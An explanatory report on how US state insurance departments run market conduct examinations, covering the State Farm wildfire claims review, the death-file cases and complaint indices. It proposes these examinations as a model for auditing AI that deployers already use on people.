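# Insurance market conduct examinations as a model for auditing deployed AI

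## Conduct regulation of US insurers and the proposal to copy it for AI

In a market conduct examination, a US state insurance department formally inspects how an insurer treats its customers when it sells policies, sets prices, decides whom to cover (underwriting) and pays or refuses claims. Examiners demand the company's records, read a sample of its files and compare what they find with state insurance law. The department can then order corrections. Illinois began these examinations in 1969, and Missouri and New Hampshire followed in 1972, according to the 2017 edition of the *Market Regulation Handbook*, the examiners' manual of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC).

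Insurers now use artificial intelligence in many of these decisions, and since December 2023 the departments have begun to apply their existing powers to it. Writers on AI policy have asked for similar oversight on a larger scale. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), which proposed supervising the developers of the most capable models, argued that regulators may need authority to demand information, investigate sites and require audits, and it drew several of its examples from financial supervision. Insurance departments have decades of practice with such powers, which is the reason for the proposal to copy their method for AI that lenders, employers or hospitals already use on people.

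"Regulation by insurance", which Trout (2025) analyses in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, is a different idea with a confusingly similar name. Under it, insurers supervise the AI companies that buy liability cover from them and press those companies to behave more safely, whereas in a market conduct examination the state supervises the insurer.

### Why the states regulate insurance

Banks and securities firms have federal regulators, but the states alone have chartered and regulated insurers for about 150 years, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Introduction to Financial Services* (2025). The arrangement goes back to *Paul v. Virginia* (1869), in which the Supreme Court held that insurance was not interstate commerce and so was outside Congress's power to regulate such commerce. The Court reversed this view in *United States v. South-Eastern Underwriters Association*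 (1944), which left the states' authority in doubt. In response, the state regulators drafted a bill and proposed it through their association, the NAIC. Senators Pat McCarran and Homer Ferguson sponsored the bill, and President Roosevelt signed it in 1945, according to the NAIC's short history of the law, *McCarran-Ferguson Act*.

A federal statute normally overrides a conflicting state law. The McCarran-Ferguson Act, codified under *Regulation of Insurance* (2023), reverses this presumption for insurance. A federal Act displaces a state law enacted "for the purpose of regulating the business of insurance" only if the Act "specifically relates to the business of insurance". The federal antitrust laws and the Federal Trade Commission Act also apply to any insurance business that the states do not regulate. The federal government has a much larger role in health insurance, through Medicare,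 Medicaid, the federal law on employee benefits and the Affordable Care Act, and in 2021 Congress removed most of the antitrust exemption for health insurers.

The wording of the 1945 Act is now relevant to AI. *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* (Levy, 2026) reported in June that Congress had stalled and states were increasingly regulating AI, six months after President Trump warned them not to. Two weeks earlier, *US House Lawmakers Release Draft Bill to Prohibit State AI Rules* (Rozen and Shepardson, 2026) reported that a bipartisan pair of House members had released a draft bill to bar states from regulating AI development. The NAIC opposes such moratoriums and warned Congress in *Artificial Intelligence and State Insurance Regulation* (2026) that they would preempt effective state oversight of insurers. That result looks less certain than the warning implies. Under the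 1945 Act, a general AI statute that never mentioned insurance would arguably leave state insurance laws standing, and a ban on regulating development would not obviously stop an examiner from reviewing how an insurer uses a model. But Congress could remove both doubts by adding a sentence that expressly bars states from regulating insurers' use of AI.

### What the NAIC can and cannot do

The NAIC is the joint body of the chief insurance regulators of the states, the District of Columbia and the US territories. It drafts model laws, publishes the Handbook, runs the databases in which departments share complaints and enforcement records, and helps them coordinate examinations of companies that operate nationally. It cannot make law, so a model law has no legal effect until a state enacts it, a process the Congressional Research Service calls lengthy and uncertain.

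Its guidance also takes effect state by state. In March 2025 Wisconsin's insurance commissioner issued *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Insurance* (2025), which follows the NAIC's own bulletin on AI almost word for word but cites state law. It cites section 628.34 of the Wisconsin Statutes in place of the NAIC's model law on unfair trade practices, and chapter 625 in place of the NAIC's model rating law. The model laws have no legal force themselves, but insurers in Wisconsin have to obey the state provisions.

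The NAIC has more influence in practice than this suggests, because a state can enact a statute that directs its examiners to the NAIC's manuals. The NAIC's *Project History* (2004) for its model law on market conduct records the concern that such references would let the association change regulatory standards by revising a handbook, with no legislature involved. The drafters responded with optional clauses on "material change" to an NAIC product and the opportunity for a hearing. Some states also complained that the model would restrict their own power to investigate.

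### Financial and market conduct examinations

State insurance departments conduct both financial and market conduct examinations of insurers. A financial examination tests whether the company can pay by checking that it has the assets and surplus the law requires. A market conduct examination tests whether the company treats people lawfully. It covers management, complaint handling, marketing and sales, agent licensing, service to policyholders, underwriting and rating, and claims. The *Market Conduct Surveillance Model Law* (2025) of the National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL), an association of state lawmakers, describes the conduct examination as "separate and distinct" from the financial one, although a department may run both at once. A Missouri regulation, reproduced on Justia, uses the same words.

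The Handbook gives a practical reason for the separation. Solvency belongs to the company as a whole, so other states can rely on the regulator in the insurer's home state. Conduct varies by place and line of business, and prompt payments elsewhere don't help a policyholder whose claim has gone unpaid for months, so each state has its own reason to examine it. But the Handbook also cautions that good or bad conduct results mostly from decisions managers make for the whole country or a whole region. AI probably strengthens that point, since a fault in a claims model used in thirty states may affect policyholders in all of them.

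Financial and market conduct examinations have a common history. A 1973 McKinsey report funded by the NAIC found financial examinations too long and too infrequent to prevent insolvencies, and regulators hoped that a quicker, narrower type would catch failing companies sooner. The NAIC's 2025 overview, *Market Conduct Regulation*, still treats deceptive sales or unfair claims practices as possible signs of financial trouble. Quality control of the regulators themselves, however, is older for solvency. The NAIC (2026) dates its formal certification of state departments' financial regulation to June 1990. For market regulation, the NAIC's *2024 Adopted Charges* describe a voluntary programme, still being developed, in which a state first certifies itself and the NAIC then assesses its progress.

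### The laws that examiners enforce

The content of these laws differs by state, but most discussion refers to four NAIC models, which the NAIC's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (2023), usually called the Model Bulletin, lists among the legal bases for overseeing AI:

- The Unfair Trade Practices Act (#880) defines unfair methods of competition and unfair or deceptive acts in insurance, and prohibits them.
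- The Unfair Claims Settlement Practices Act (#900) sets standards for how an insurer investigates and disposes of claims.
- The Property and Casualty Model Rating Law (#1780) requires that rates not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. The last phrase is a term of art, and its central meaning is charging different prices to people whose expected cost is the same.
- The Market Conduct Surveillance Model Law (#693) is procedural. It tells a department how to screen the market, make inquiries and examine companies, and leaves the duties owed to customers to other statutes.

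None of the four laws is about AI. Regulators hold that none needs to be, because the duties apply to the insurer's decision however it was made. According to the NAIC's 2026 brief, the laws apply whether the decisions come from "humans, algorithms, or third-party vendors".

### Where AI may enter one denied claim

The Model Bulletin describes the use of AI throughout the life of an insurance policy, from product design and marketing to claims and fraud detection. Suppose a pipe bursts in a homeowner's kitchen and her insurer refuses to pay, on the ground that the leak was gradual and the policy covers only sudden ones. Well before the pipe burst, a predictive model may have set her premium, and another may have steered her towards a policy with that exclusion.

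After she files the claim, an image model may estimate the damage from her photographs. A fraud score may move her file into a slower queue. A language model may compare the plumber's report with the policy wording, recommend a denial and draft the letter. A human adjuster then approves the denial, perhaps after reading only the recommendation rather than the file. The insurer may have bought several of these tools from other companies.

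The rating law governs the premium, and the claims settlement law governs the investigation and refusal. A misleading description of the policy could breach the trade practices law. But when an examiner opens the file a year later, it might contain only the photographs, the letter and the adjuster's name.

According to InsuranceNewsNet's *State insurance regulator on pace of AI rules*, the news outlet STAT reported that the health insurer UnitedHealth had used an algorithm to cut off care to older patients. STAT cited internal documents in which managers set clinical staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the number of days the algorithm projected. If that is accurate, employees still formally made the decisions but had very little room to depart from the forecast.

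The homeowner can complain to her state's insurance department, which may take up her case. Under NCOIL's model, resolving one person's complaint does not count as a market conduct action. The examiner looks at the insurer's general business practice, including whether it has refused other people in the same way and whether the law allowed it to.

### What an audit of deployed AI is

Deployed AI is an AI system already in use on real people or cases. An audit of it is an inspection, by someone independent of the people who run the system, of what the system has done and how its operator controls it, measured against a standard set beforehand. The requirement for a standard comes from *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (2021), an analysis of the European Union's draft AI Act, which describes the main purpose of auditing as showing adherence to a predefined baseline. In *A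 Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) found that compliance audits of AI lacked agreed practices, procedures and standards, and they took financial auditing as their model. The insurance examination is an alternative model, in which an insurance department decides whom to examine and about what, whereas a company ordinarily hires its own financial auditor.

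Testing before release assesses how a system is likely to behave, using cases that the tester picks. It cannot show what happened after claims staff began to rely on the system, or after the claims changed. The draft EU Act required providers of high-risk systems to pass a conformity assessment before sale and then monitor performance for the system's lifetime. Because providers do this monitoring themselves, an outside auditor could use the results but would still have to check them.

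Certification begins when a party applies for it. *A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes Malta's scheme for AI systems, in which the applicant submits documents to the national technology authority. An approved, independent auditor then checks whether the code matches the applicant's blueprint, and the authority decides whether to issue the certificate. The auditor also looks at continuing operations, so certification can cover a system after its release. But a firm with something to hide can choose not to apply, whereas an insurer cannot decline a market conduct examination.

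A court does examine real decisions and can compel evidence, but only if someone knows about the harm and can afford to sue. The homeowner with the burst pipe might sue and win without anyone learning how many of her neighbours received the same letter.

A market conduct examination also differs from most proposed AI audits because examiners inspect the deployer, meaning the firm that uses a system to make decisions about its customers, regardless of who built the system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by contrast, calls for outside assessment of safety and security practices at the leading AI developers.

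### The case for the template

The template is changing. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reports that the association has widened its trial of a method for evaluating insurers' AI, and *A New Playbook for Market Conduct*, from the law firm Carlton Fields, describes how an NAIC working group spent much of 2026 reviewing the whole examination framework. The argument for copying the template rests on six premises and does not depend on the details under review. It needs all six premises. For example, an authority that holds every record but has no standard to apply can describe a decision but cannot call it unlawful. A premise may also hold for one kind of system and fail for another, because a rating formula with a few dozen readable weights differs greatly from an AI agent that gathers documents, contacts a repair firm and closes a claim with no human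 input between the steps.

1. **An authority can compel the deployer's records.** State law gives insurance departments this power over the companies they license. The Model Bulletin tells insurers to expect requests about their governance of AI, their inventories of models, the data behind a given model and the tests they ran on it.

2. **A sample of records shows how decisions are made.** No examiner can read every file, so the method infers a company's general practice from a selection. For AI, the premise requires that the files preserve enough of what the system received and produced.

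3. **Complaints and reported data show where to look.** Departments cannot examine everyone, and they choose their targets partly from what customers report and what insurers file. In 1979 the investigative arm of Congress, then called the General Accounting Office, criticised the states for failing to analyse complaints systematically, and by mid-1991 the NAIC had a national complaints database.

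4. **A legal standard lets an examiner call an outcome wrong.** At a minimum, under the Model Bulletin, insurers' decisions must not be "inaccurate, arbitrary, capricious, or unfairly discriminatory". An examiner has to be able to apply those words to a particular price or denial that a model produced.

5. **The examined firm can explain and change its system.** A finding leads to correction only if the company understands its software well enough to answer questions about it and controls it well enough to alter it. This covers purchased software too. The NAIC working group's view, as Carlton Fields reports it, is that an insurer remains responsible for compliance when a vendor does the work.

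6. **Examinations are frequent, skilled and forceful enough to change conduct.** This premise concerns the regulator's calendar, its staff and its penalties. An insurer has to expect that examiners will come, that they will understand what they find, and that a bad result will cost more than the practice earned.

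## How a market conduct examination works

In June 2025, California's insurance commissioner, Ricardo Lara, ordered a market conduct examination of the home insurer State Farm General (Carrier Management, 2026). Survivors of that January's Palisades and Eaton fires in Los Angeles County complained that the company kept changing their adjusters, delayed payments and reworked estimates to pay less. The results are in the California Department of Insurance's *Report of the Targeted Market Conduct Examination of the Claims Practices* (2026), and the case illustrates most of the steps below.

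The general procedure comes from the NAIC's Handbook, and this report uses the 2017 edition. Some states have made the Handbook binding. The Washington Administrative Code's *Procedures manuals* requires the state's examiners to follow the version in effect when they began the examination. NAIC revisions therefore take effect there automatically, as critics of the model law on market conduct had feared.

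### Calling the examination and setting its scope

When complaints or market data point to a company, the department's staff write a memorandum justifying the examination and estimating its time and cost. Under the Handbook, the company normally receives at least 60 days' notice. The notice letter sets out the scope, the period under review, the legal basis and the billing arrangements, because insurers commonly reimburse the cost. A department can skip the notice if it suspects the company would destroy records, or if delay would harm policyholders.

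A company could replace a model in sixty days. It would still have the claim files from the period under review, but an examiner might never see the model that helped produce them unless the company had kept the old version.

A comprehensive examination covers nearly all of a company's practices, from advertising to claims, while a targeted one covers a single line of business or practice. NCOIL's *Market Conduct Model* (2025) also defines a comprehensive examination as one that the department conducts without a specific cause. Missouri's regulation (on Justia) links targeted examinations to the results of market analysis. California's examination of State Farm General was targeted, since it covered only claims from two fires.

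Departments can also use cheaper methods, such as sending written questions or conducting a "desk examination" from their own offices. In one version, the company examines itself under the department's instructions and the department reviews the result. If the result looks unreliable, the department can switch to another method. Many proposals for AI audits rely on similar self-assessment, often without giving anyone the power to switch methods.

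California's insurance department began examining State Farm while the insurer was still making payment decisions on claims. According to S&P Global (2025), the department expected the review to take several months and saw an advantage in this timing. The examiners read open claims as well as closed ones, which makes this case closer to a continuing audit than most examinations of past conduct are.

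### Data requests and samples

The examiners first ask for a data file that lists every policy, claim or complaint within the scope. The request specifies the columns, which for claims might include the dates when the company learned of the loss, first contacted the customer, made a decision and paid.

The examiners then check the list by comparing its totals with the insurer's annual financial statement and the department's own complaint records, looking for impossible values and removing duplicates. The Handbook especially cautions against lists that the company has already shortened. If company programmers reduce 500,000 policies to 500 before the examiner chooses 50, they may, intentionally or not, have dropped everything from one ZIP code or every claim closed without payment. An AI deployer that decides which logs to hand over creates the same problem.

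The examiners draw a random sample from the verified list, giving every file the same chance of selection. Their conclusions apply only to the population on that list. In the Handbook's example, the error rate at an underwriting office in Chicago is no evidence about an office in Philadelphia. But if both offices use the same model, a fault found in Chicago is a reason to look for it in Philadelphia, where it may occur at a different rate because the customers differ. A sample that mixes decisions from before and after a model update averages the two versions and may not describe either accurately.

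Examiners can also divide the population into groups and sample each one separately, a method called stratified sampling. In the State Farm examination they drew 70 of 5,336 closed claims, 70 of 3,978 open claims and 70 of 2,900 claims for smoke and ash damage. They added 10 of the 87 claims in which a customer had complained directly to the company.

### Reading a file against a standard

The Handbook lists standards for each area of business, with the documents to collect and the checks to perform. Claims Standard 5, for example, is "Claim files are adequately documented." To apply it, an examiner gathers the state's rules, the company's claims manuals and internal audits, its electronic activity records and the sampled files. The examiner then checks whether each file meets the state's documentation requirements and contains enough to justify the final decision on the claim.

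The detailed requirements are in state law. California, for example, requires insurers to keep notes and work papers from which an examiner can reconstruct the important events and their dates. It also has a specific rule on depreciation, the deduction for age and wear. In one State Farm file, the company had deducted a flat 15%, or $16,792.78, from a payment for personal belongings. The notes gave no age, life expectancy or condition for the individual items. The examiners cited the file, and State Farm agreed with them. The missing justification was itself a violation, so the examiners didn't have to work out the correct deduction first.

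This is useful for auditing AI, where the correct output is often hard to establish. For the homeowner whose insurer blamed a gradual leak, photographs, a denial letter and an adjuster's name would probably not justify that conclusion, so her file should fail. With a plumber's report, it might pass. If the adjuster relied on a language model's recommendation, that recommendation arguably belongs in the file as a work paper, though Standard 5 does not mention model outputs. But an insurer could satisfy the standard with a fluent explanation that had little to do with how the model reached its recommendation.

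Timeliness standards need less judgement. The examiner takes the dates from the file, counts the days and compares them with the legal deadline, leaving out delays beyond the company's control. California gives an insurer 40 days after proof of a claim to accept or deny it, and 30 days after acceptance to pay. State Farm accepted one claim for damage to a pool and driveway 94 days late.

For the statistics, each file either passes or fails. A file that breaks a standard in three ways fails once if the examiner is measuring compliance with the whole standard, but it can fail three times if the examiner is measuring each test separately. The number of violations can therefore be much larger than the number of faulty files. State Farm's 398 alleged violations came from 114 of the 220 files, according to PropertyCasualty360's *California cracks down on State Farm after probe finds systemic wildfire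 claims* (2026).

### From criticism to re-examination

When examiners think they have found a violation, they send the company a written "criticism". The company has to explain or admit the error within a set period, and its answer becomes part of the examination record.

Some of these exchanges are disputes about what the law means. In 21 instances, State Farm had taken depreciation on parts of buildings such as foundations, framing and steel reinforcing bars. California law allows this only for parts that owners normally repair or replace during the property's useful life. State Farm answered that all physical property has a limited life. The department replied that these parts last for decades unless something damages them, and recorded the issue as unresolved.

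After reviewing the files, the examiners meet the company's managers, draft a report and send it to the company for comment. If the two sides still disagree, they can hold an informal conference and then a formal hearing. A report "by test" gives the result of each test, whereas a report "by exception" covers only the problems. California reported on State Farm by exception, and cautioned that not criticising a practice did not mean accepting it. If departments report on AI by exception, the public will not learn which models the examiners reviewed and found acceptable.

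The department, not the examiner, decides whether to close the matter, impose a penalty or negotiate a consent order, in which the company agrees to specified terms. Restitution often starts before this decision, because companies reopen the files that examiners criticise. The State Farm examination recovered $41,914.90 for policyholders this way.

A re-examination checks whether the company has carried out the order. It is usually shorter than the original examination and covers only the earlier problems. That scope may be too narrow for a model, since a change that corrects decisions on one group's claims can alter decisions for other groups.

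### The 7% and 10% benchmarks

Every large insurer makes mistakes, so examiners need a way to tell occasional errors from a regular practice. Under one test in the NAIC's model laws on trade practices and claims, a company breaks the law if it commits a prohibited act often enough "to indicate a general business practice". Under the 2017 Handbook, examiners presume such a practice if they find errors in more than 7% of claim files or 10% of other files.

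The Handbook explains the origin of these figures only with the word "historically", and it cites no study or calculation. The figures are best understood as conventions that help states treat companies alike, and are not evidence that a 7% error rate is acceptable for an AI system. The NAIC strongly encourages states to use them where the law has a frequency test, unless the state's courts have set another standard. Under many other insurance laws, a single act is a violation. The California report on State Farm, for example, counts alleged violations and applies no percentage limit.

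Examiners also use the same percentages to decide how many files to read. The Handbook recommends starting with a fairly small sample to rule out a true error rate of 7% or more with 95% confidence. For a population of 10,000 claims, this means 109 files. If the examiner finds three errors or fewer, the test ends. If the examiner finds four, which is only 3.7% of the sample, they draw a second, larger sample. For files other than claims, the examiner reads 116 and draws a second sample after the seventh error.

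Failing this initial test means only that the examiner cannot yet rule out a general practice of errors. The second sample is supposed to estimate the actual error rate, but it can also be inconclusive. In one of the Handbook's examples, an examiner finds eight errors in 160 files, a rate of 5%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6% to 8.4%, so the true rate could be above or below the 7% benchmark.

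### What a sample of 100 files can miss

The Handbook acknowledges that a number of states simply begin with a standard sample, such as 50 or 100 files. Suppose a department reads 100 claim files and applies the 7% limit directly, so that a company passes with seven errors or fewer. If a share *p* of all the company's files is wrong, the chance that the sample contains exactly *k* wrong files is

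C(100, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(100 − *k*),

where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* files from 100. Adding the results for *k* = 0 to 7 gives the company's chance of passing.

A company with a true error rate of 10%, well above the limit, passes about 21% of the time. One with a true rate of 5% fails about 13% of the time. The table compares this simple rule with the Handbook's initial sample of 109, assuming a large population.

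| True error rate | Chance of failing a 7% limit on 100 files | Chance of a second sample under the Handbook's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1% | 41% |
| 5% | 13% | 80% |
| 7% | 40% | 95% |
| 10% | 79% | Over 99% |

Under the Handbook's rule, examiners almost never clear a company with a 10% error rate, but they often have to read a second sample from companies whose true rate is within the limit. The NAIC accepts the extra reading because it considers a missed problem worse than wasted work.

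Neither rule does much to protect a small group. Suppose a model wrongly denies every claim from people whose homes have an unusual type of plumbing, and these people account for 1% of claims. The chance that a random sample of 100 files includes none of their claims, and so misses the fault, is 0.99^100, or about 37%. With 70 files, the number California drew from each of its main categories, the chance is about 49%.

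A sample of 299 files raises the chance of including at least one such file to 95%. But one wrong denial among 299 files looks like an isolated mistake, and the company passes easily, even though an insurer that handles 200,000 claims a year would have wronged 2,000 people. The benchmark measures how common errors are across all files, so it can't detect when every decision for one group is wrong.

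Stratified sampling would expose the fault immediately if the examiner knew which group to sample, because every file from the affected group would be wrong. Complaints may help identify the group. Otherwise, someone has to search the whole population.

### Repeated errors and testing every file

Human adjusters' errors tend to have different causes and affect different customers. One adjuster forgets a letter during a busy week, another misreads a lease, and a third gets the mileage rate wrong. A random sample therefore gives a fair picture of the overall error rate. A model applies the same learned or programmed rule to each case, so if the rule is wrong for some combination of facts, the model will tend to be wrong whenever that combination occurs and right elsewhere.

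In one claim in the State Farm report, the company prepared a rebuilding estimate with the labour setting for repairs and remodelling instead of the one for new construction. This was one person's mistake and affected one estimate, but if that setting had been the default in an automated system, it would have affected the estimate for every destroyed house.

People can also repeat the same error when they follow bad instructions. In at least 12 of the sampled State Farm files, the company refused to pay for environmental testing and cited a policy clause about its right to inspect a property. That clause concerns whether a home is insurable and has nothing to do with claims. The same wrong reason in a dozen letters suggests that a shared template or instruction is more likely than a dozen separate mistakes. Language models can give different answers for the same file, which makes their errors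 somewhat less regular than a formula's.

Repetition also makes an error easier to find by computer. The Handbook encourages examiners to test the whole population wherever the data allow, and describes several such tests:

- Some states require a car policy to cover injuries by uninsured drivers up to the same limit as injuries the policyholder causes, unless the customer declines in writing. The examiner extracts every policy with a lower limit and asks the company for the signed waivers.
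- A company says that homes less than 20 years old qualify for its preferred policy. The examiner calculates the age of every insured home, finds those on the wrong policy and counts the errors by ZIP code. A cluster could reveal redlining, the practice of denying service or offering worse terms to particular neighbourhoods.
- State law sets a deadline for contacting claimants. The examiner computes the number of days for every claim and looks for patterns among the late ones.

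The ZIP code test can find errors that the sample of 100 misses. It reports errors separately for each area, so a fault that affects 1% of customers stands out if those customers live in the same area. The test works equally well whether a person or a model made the decision.

The Handbook has another shortcut for insurers that calculate premiums by computer. The examiner calculates premiums by hand for policies from various classes and territories. If the results match the insurer's, the examiner can assume that the program is correct and check only the data entered for the other policies. This relies on the program calculating every premium the same way, and it suits a simple rating formula. It is much less convincing for a model with hundreds of interacting variables, because a few cases cover so little of what the model might do.

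Testing every file also has limits, because the examiner must be able to state the rule precisely and the company must have recorded the relevant facts. According to the Handbook, many claims systems record the date the company learned of a loss but not the date it had enough information to pay. The recorded dates may also be wrong, so examiners still check some of them against the underlying files. As of 2017, the NAIC described its own examples for audit software as theoretical and untested in the field.

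Someone has to read the plumber's report to decide whether a kitchen leak was gradual, because a database query can't determine that. It makes sense to test every decision for the things a computer can check, use the results to find suspicious groups of decisions, and then have examiners read a sample from each group. This approach should work well for deployed AI if the operator keeps the inputs and outputs of each decision.

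### The death-file examinations

The largest precedent for examining an automated practice involved a simple task, comparing life insurers' customer records with the Death Master File, the US Social Security Administration's list of people who have died. *Symetra Settles Death Master File Claim* (Postal, 2014) describes regulators' allegation that insurers used the file for annuities with lifetime payments but not to find the beneficiaries of life insurance. A customer's death ordinarily ends the payments on such an annuity but requires the company to pay out on a life insurance policy, so the insurers were allegedly using the file only where it tended to save them money.

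On September 22, 2009, Illinois and Florida began a joint examination of MetLife's use of the file, according to the *Multistate MetLife Regulatory Settlement Agreement* (2012). The NAIC set up a task force to coordinate the work in 2011, and the states went on to examine the forty largest life insurers. Individual states managed particular cases, such as the examination of MassMutual that New Hampshire began in December 2012, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *MassMutual Subject Of Multistate Targeted Market Conduct Exam* (2013).

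The examiners looked at each company's procedures for paying claims and finding beneficiaries, and at how it used the death file. A random sample of claim files would have missed beneficiaries who didn't know that a policy existed, because they never filed a claim. To find these cases, someone had to start from the list of policies and check which of the insured people had died. The same gap exists for AI that decides who sees an advertisement or receives an invitation to apply, because the people it passes over leave no application to review.

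New York Life agreed to pay the participating states $15 million in its settlement, and by then companies holding over half of the national market had agreed to change their practices, according to the Illinois Department of Insurance's *Department of Insurance Announces a Multi-Million Dollar Settlement with New York Life* (2013). Wink's *Symetra to Pay $1.2 Million to States in Latest Death Master File* (2014) reported that the examinations had returned more than $1 billion to beneficiaries by November 2014, when Symetra became the fifteenth insurer to settle.

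The agreements also changed how the companies' matching worked. Prudential agreed to search the file more often and to use broader criteria for a match, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Prudential, 7 States Settle Death Master File Probe*. The company also had to follow a prescribed method for locating beneficiaries and turn over unclaimed money to the states, and it had three years to phase in the changes. Regulators had in effect specified how an automated process should behave. This is good evidence that an examined firm can change its system, although a matching rule is far easier to adjust than a trained model.

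The evidence on legal standards is weaker. In September 2013, three life insurers that Illinois had begun to examine sued the state's insurance department. *Life Insurers Go On Offense*, by Gosselin, Serfass and O'Driscoll, explains that the insurers asked a court to declare that they had no duty to search the death file at all. The companies that settled never fully tested that question. Examiners had found a practice that looked plainly unfair and had obtained large payments for it, but it was debatable whether existing law prohibited the practice. Regulators who apply general duties of fairness to AI should expect the same challenge.

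### The findings against State Farm General

In the State Farm examination, the examiners read claim files, which is the more usual method. The largest group of alleged violations, 79 of the 398, concerned status letters that the company sent late or not at all. Another 41 concerned settlement cheques with the wrong payees. The examiners also cited 20 settlement offers as unreasonably low, and State Farm accepted 15 of those findings.

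Two general findings concerned practices that recurred across files. First, the examiners found that State Farm had misused the inspection clause to deny testing costs. State Farm agreed that it had cited the wrong clause and promised to stop using it for this purpose, but denied that the letters amounted to a general business practice. Second, the examiners found six files in which State Farm had charged the cost of testing for smoke contamination against the customer's policy limit, which left less money to rebuild. State Farm defended this practice and did not change it.

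The company blamed most of the errors it admitted on oversights by individual claim handlers and called them "file-specific". Its usual remedy was to hold team meetings. This defence depends on errors being scattered, so it would be much harder to make if a model had produced the same error in every affected file. None of the report's 30 numbered findings concerns an algorithm or AI, so the case shows how the method works on claims handling in general but doesn't test it on a model.

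State Farm also objected to the evidence, saying in a statement quoted in California Insider's *California Insurance Regulators Say State Farm Mishandled Wildfire Claims* that the department had relied on 220 files and that most of the issues were administrative. The complaint about sample size is weak. Bloomberg Law's *State Farm Faces Millions in Penalties for LA Wildfire Claims* (2026) reports that the company had received about 11,300 residential claims from the fires, but a random sample's precision depends far more on the number of files sampled than on the total number of claims. The examiners found faults in 114 of the 220 files, or 52%. Because they took equal numbers from categories of different sizes, that figure would need weighting to estimate the rate for all fire claims, though no plausible weighting would bring it close to 7%.

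The point about administrative errors is stronger. A missing fraud warning on a form and an estimate that leaves a family unable to rebuild each count as one violation. The examination recovered $41,914.90, a modest sum for 398 violations, though it covers only the sampled files and excludes money that State Farm had already paid by the time the department asked. One such payment, for lost rent, was $96,039.53. An AI audit that counted faulty outputs in the same way would also be a poor measure of harm unless it recorded how much each error harmed the person affected.

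The department adopted the report on May 1, 2026. Three days later, in *California takes legal action against State Farm after investigation finds widespread mishandling* (2026), it announced an enforcement action and said it was seeking the largest penalties after a disaster this century. The company rejected any suggestion of a general practice of mishandling claims, as the Washington Examiner's *State Farm rejects California's allegations of mishandling Los Angeles wildfire claims* (2026) reported. The case concerns State Farm General's certificate of authority, its licence to sell insurance in California. In June, the survivors' group Every Fire Survivor's Network (2026) petitioned to take part in the proceedings.

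## Complaints and market data as warning signals

California examined State Farm General after fire survivors complained. An insurance department has far more insurers than it can examine, so its staff first screen the whole market for companies that look unusual, a process called market analysis. A model law on data reporting from NCOIL (2026) defines market analysis as work that sets a baseline and identifies patterns in insurers' practices, and adds that it "does not establish compliance or non-compliance". A high complaint count is therefore a reason to open a company's files, but does not by itself prove a violation.

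### From one complaint to an examination

The homeowner with the burst pipe can write to her state's insurance department. Staff send her complaint to the insurer, which must respond, and then decide whether the insurer was at fault. They also code the complaint by type of coverage, reason (such as a delay or a denied claim) and result. The codes let the department count complaints, but they leave out most of what she wrote. The code for a denied claim is the same whether an adjuster or a model made the decision. Even a special code for automated decisions would record only what the customer knew or guessed.

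The departments pass coded complaints to the NAIC's national database. It received 195,669 confirmed complaints for 2008, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC Cites Top Insurance Complaints For 2008*. The NAIC does not collect every complaint from every state, so the national figures are incomplete.

Under the NAIC's Handbook, each stage of market analysis covers fewer companies and takes more work. In the baseline analysis, staff compare all the companies in a market using data they already have, such as complaints and premiums. In a Level 1 analysis, an analyst answers a set of questions about one company that stood out, mostly using the NAIC's databases. In a Level 2 analysis, the analyst consults other sources, such as other states' regulators or the company's filings. The department then decides whether to write a letter, ask for more data or call an examination. A problem that doesn't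 show up in the baseline data will probably never reach Level 1 unless someone outside the department reports it.

### The complaint index

Large insurers get more complaints because they have more customers. The complaint index corrects for this:

complaint index = company's share of all complaints ÷ company's share of all premium

An insurer with 3% of the complaints and 2% of the premium has a complaint index of 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5, or 50% more complaints than expected for its size. The Missouri Department of Commerce and Insurance multiplies the result by 100, so the same company would score 150 there.

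Premium is a convenient measure of an insurer's size, but using it in a complaint index can make an insurer that overcharges look better. If an insurer overcharges all its customers by 5% and nobody notices, its premium rises but its complaints don't, so its index improves by nearly 5%.

The index is also very unstable for small companies. These car insurers appear in the Indiana Department of Insurance's *2024 Auto Index* and *Auto Complaint Index 2025*:

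| Insurer | Year | Premium | Complaints | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allstate Property & Casualty | 2024 | $358.3 million | 13 | 0.77 |
| Allstate Property & Casualty | 2025 | $305.5 million | 12 | 0.81 |
| American Freedom | 2024 | $28.0 million | 10 | 7.60 |
| American Freedom | 2025 | $33.3 million | 8 | 4.97 |
| Branch | 2024 | $1.2 million | 2 | 35.84 |
| AssuranceAmerica | 2025 | $1.7 million | 1 | 12.35 |

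The published values imply an average of roughly one complaint for every $21 million of premium. A company of AssuranceAmerica's size that treated its customers as well as the average insurer would average about 0.08 complaints a year. Its index would be zero in about twelve years out of thirteen, and a single complaint in the other year would push it above 12, so neither score would be much use as a measure of its conduct.

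The index is more informative when the counts are larger or the pattern persists. Allstate Property & Casualty's index barely changed between the two years. American Freedom had ten complaints in 2024, when an average company of its size would have had one or two, and eight in 2025. An analyst should look into that, though the cause may be the kind of driver the company insures rather than how it handles claims.

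Oregon's complaint index counts only confirmed complaints. ACE American had five complaints about car insurance in each of 2024 and 2025. The department confirmed none of the 2024 complaints and one of the 2025 complaints, so the company's index rose from 0 in the Oregon Division of Financial Regulation's *Auto Companies 2024* to 12.27 in *Auto Companies 2025*. Counting only confirmed complaints excludes groundless ones, but it could also exclude many complaints about AI, because staff who can't work out why a model refused a claim may be unable to confirm that the refusal was wrong.

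Small complaint counts would be a common problem in audits of deployed AI, because many of the firms that use it are small. If twenty small insurers buy the same claims model and each receives one complaint about it, each complaint looks like bad luck. A complaint index calculated for the model would show the problem, but the insurance department would need to know which companies use the model.

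### What insurers report about automated decisions

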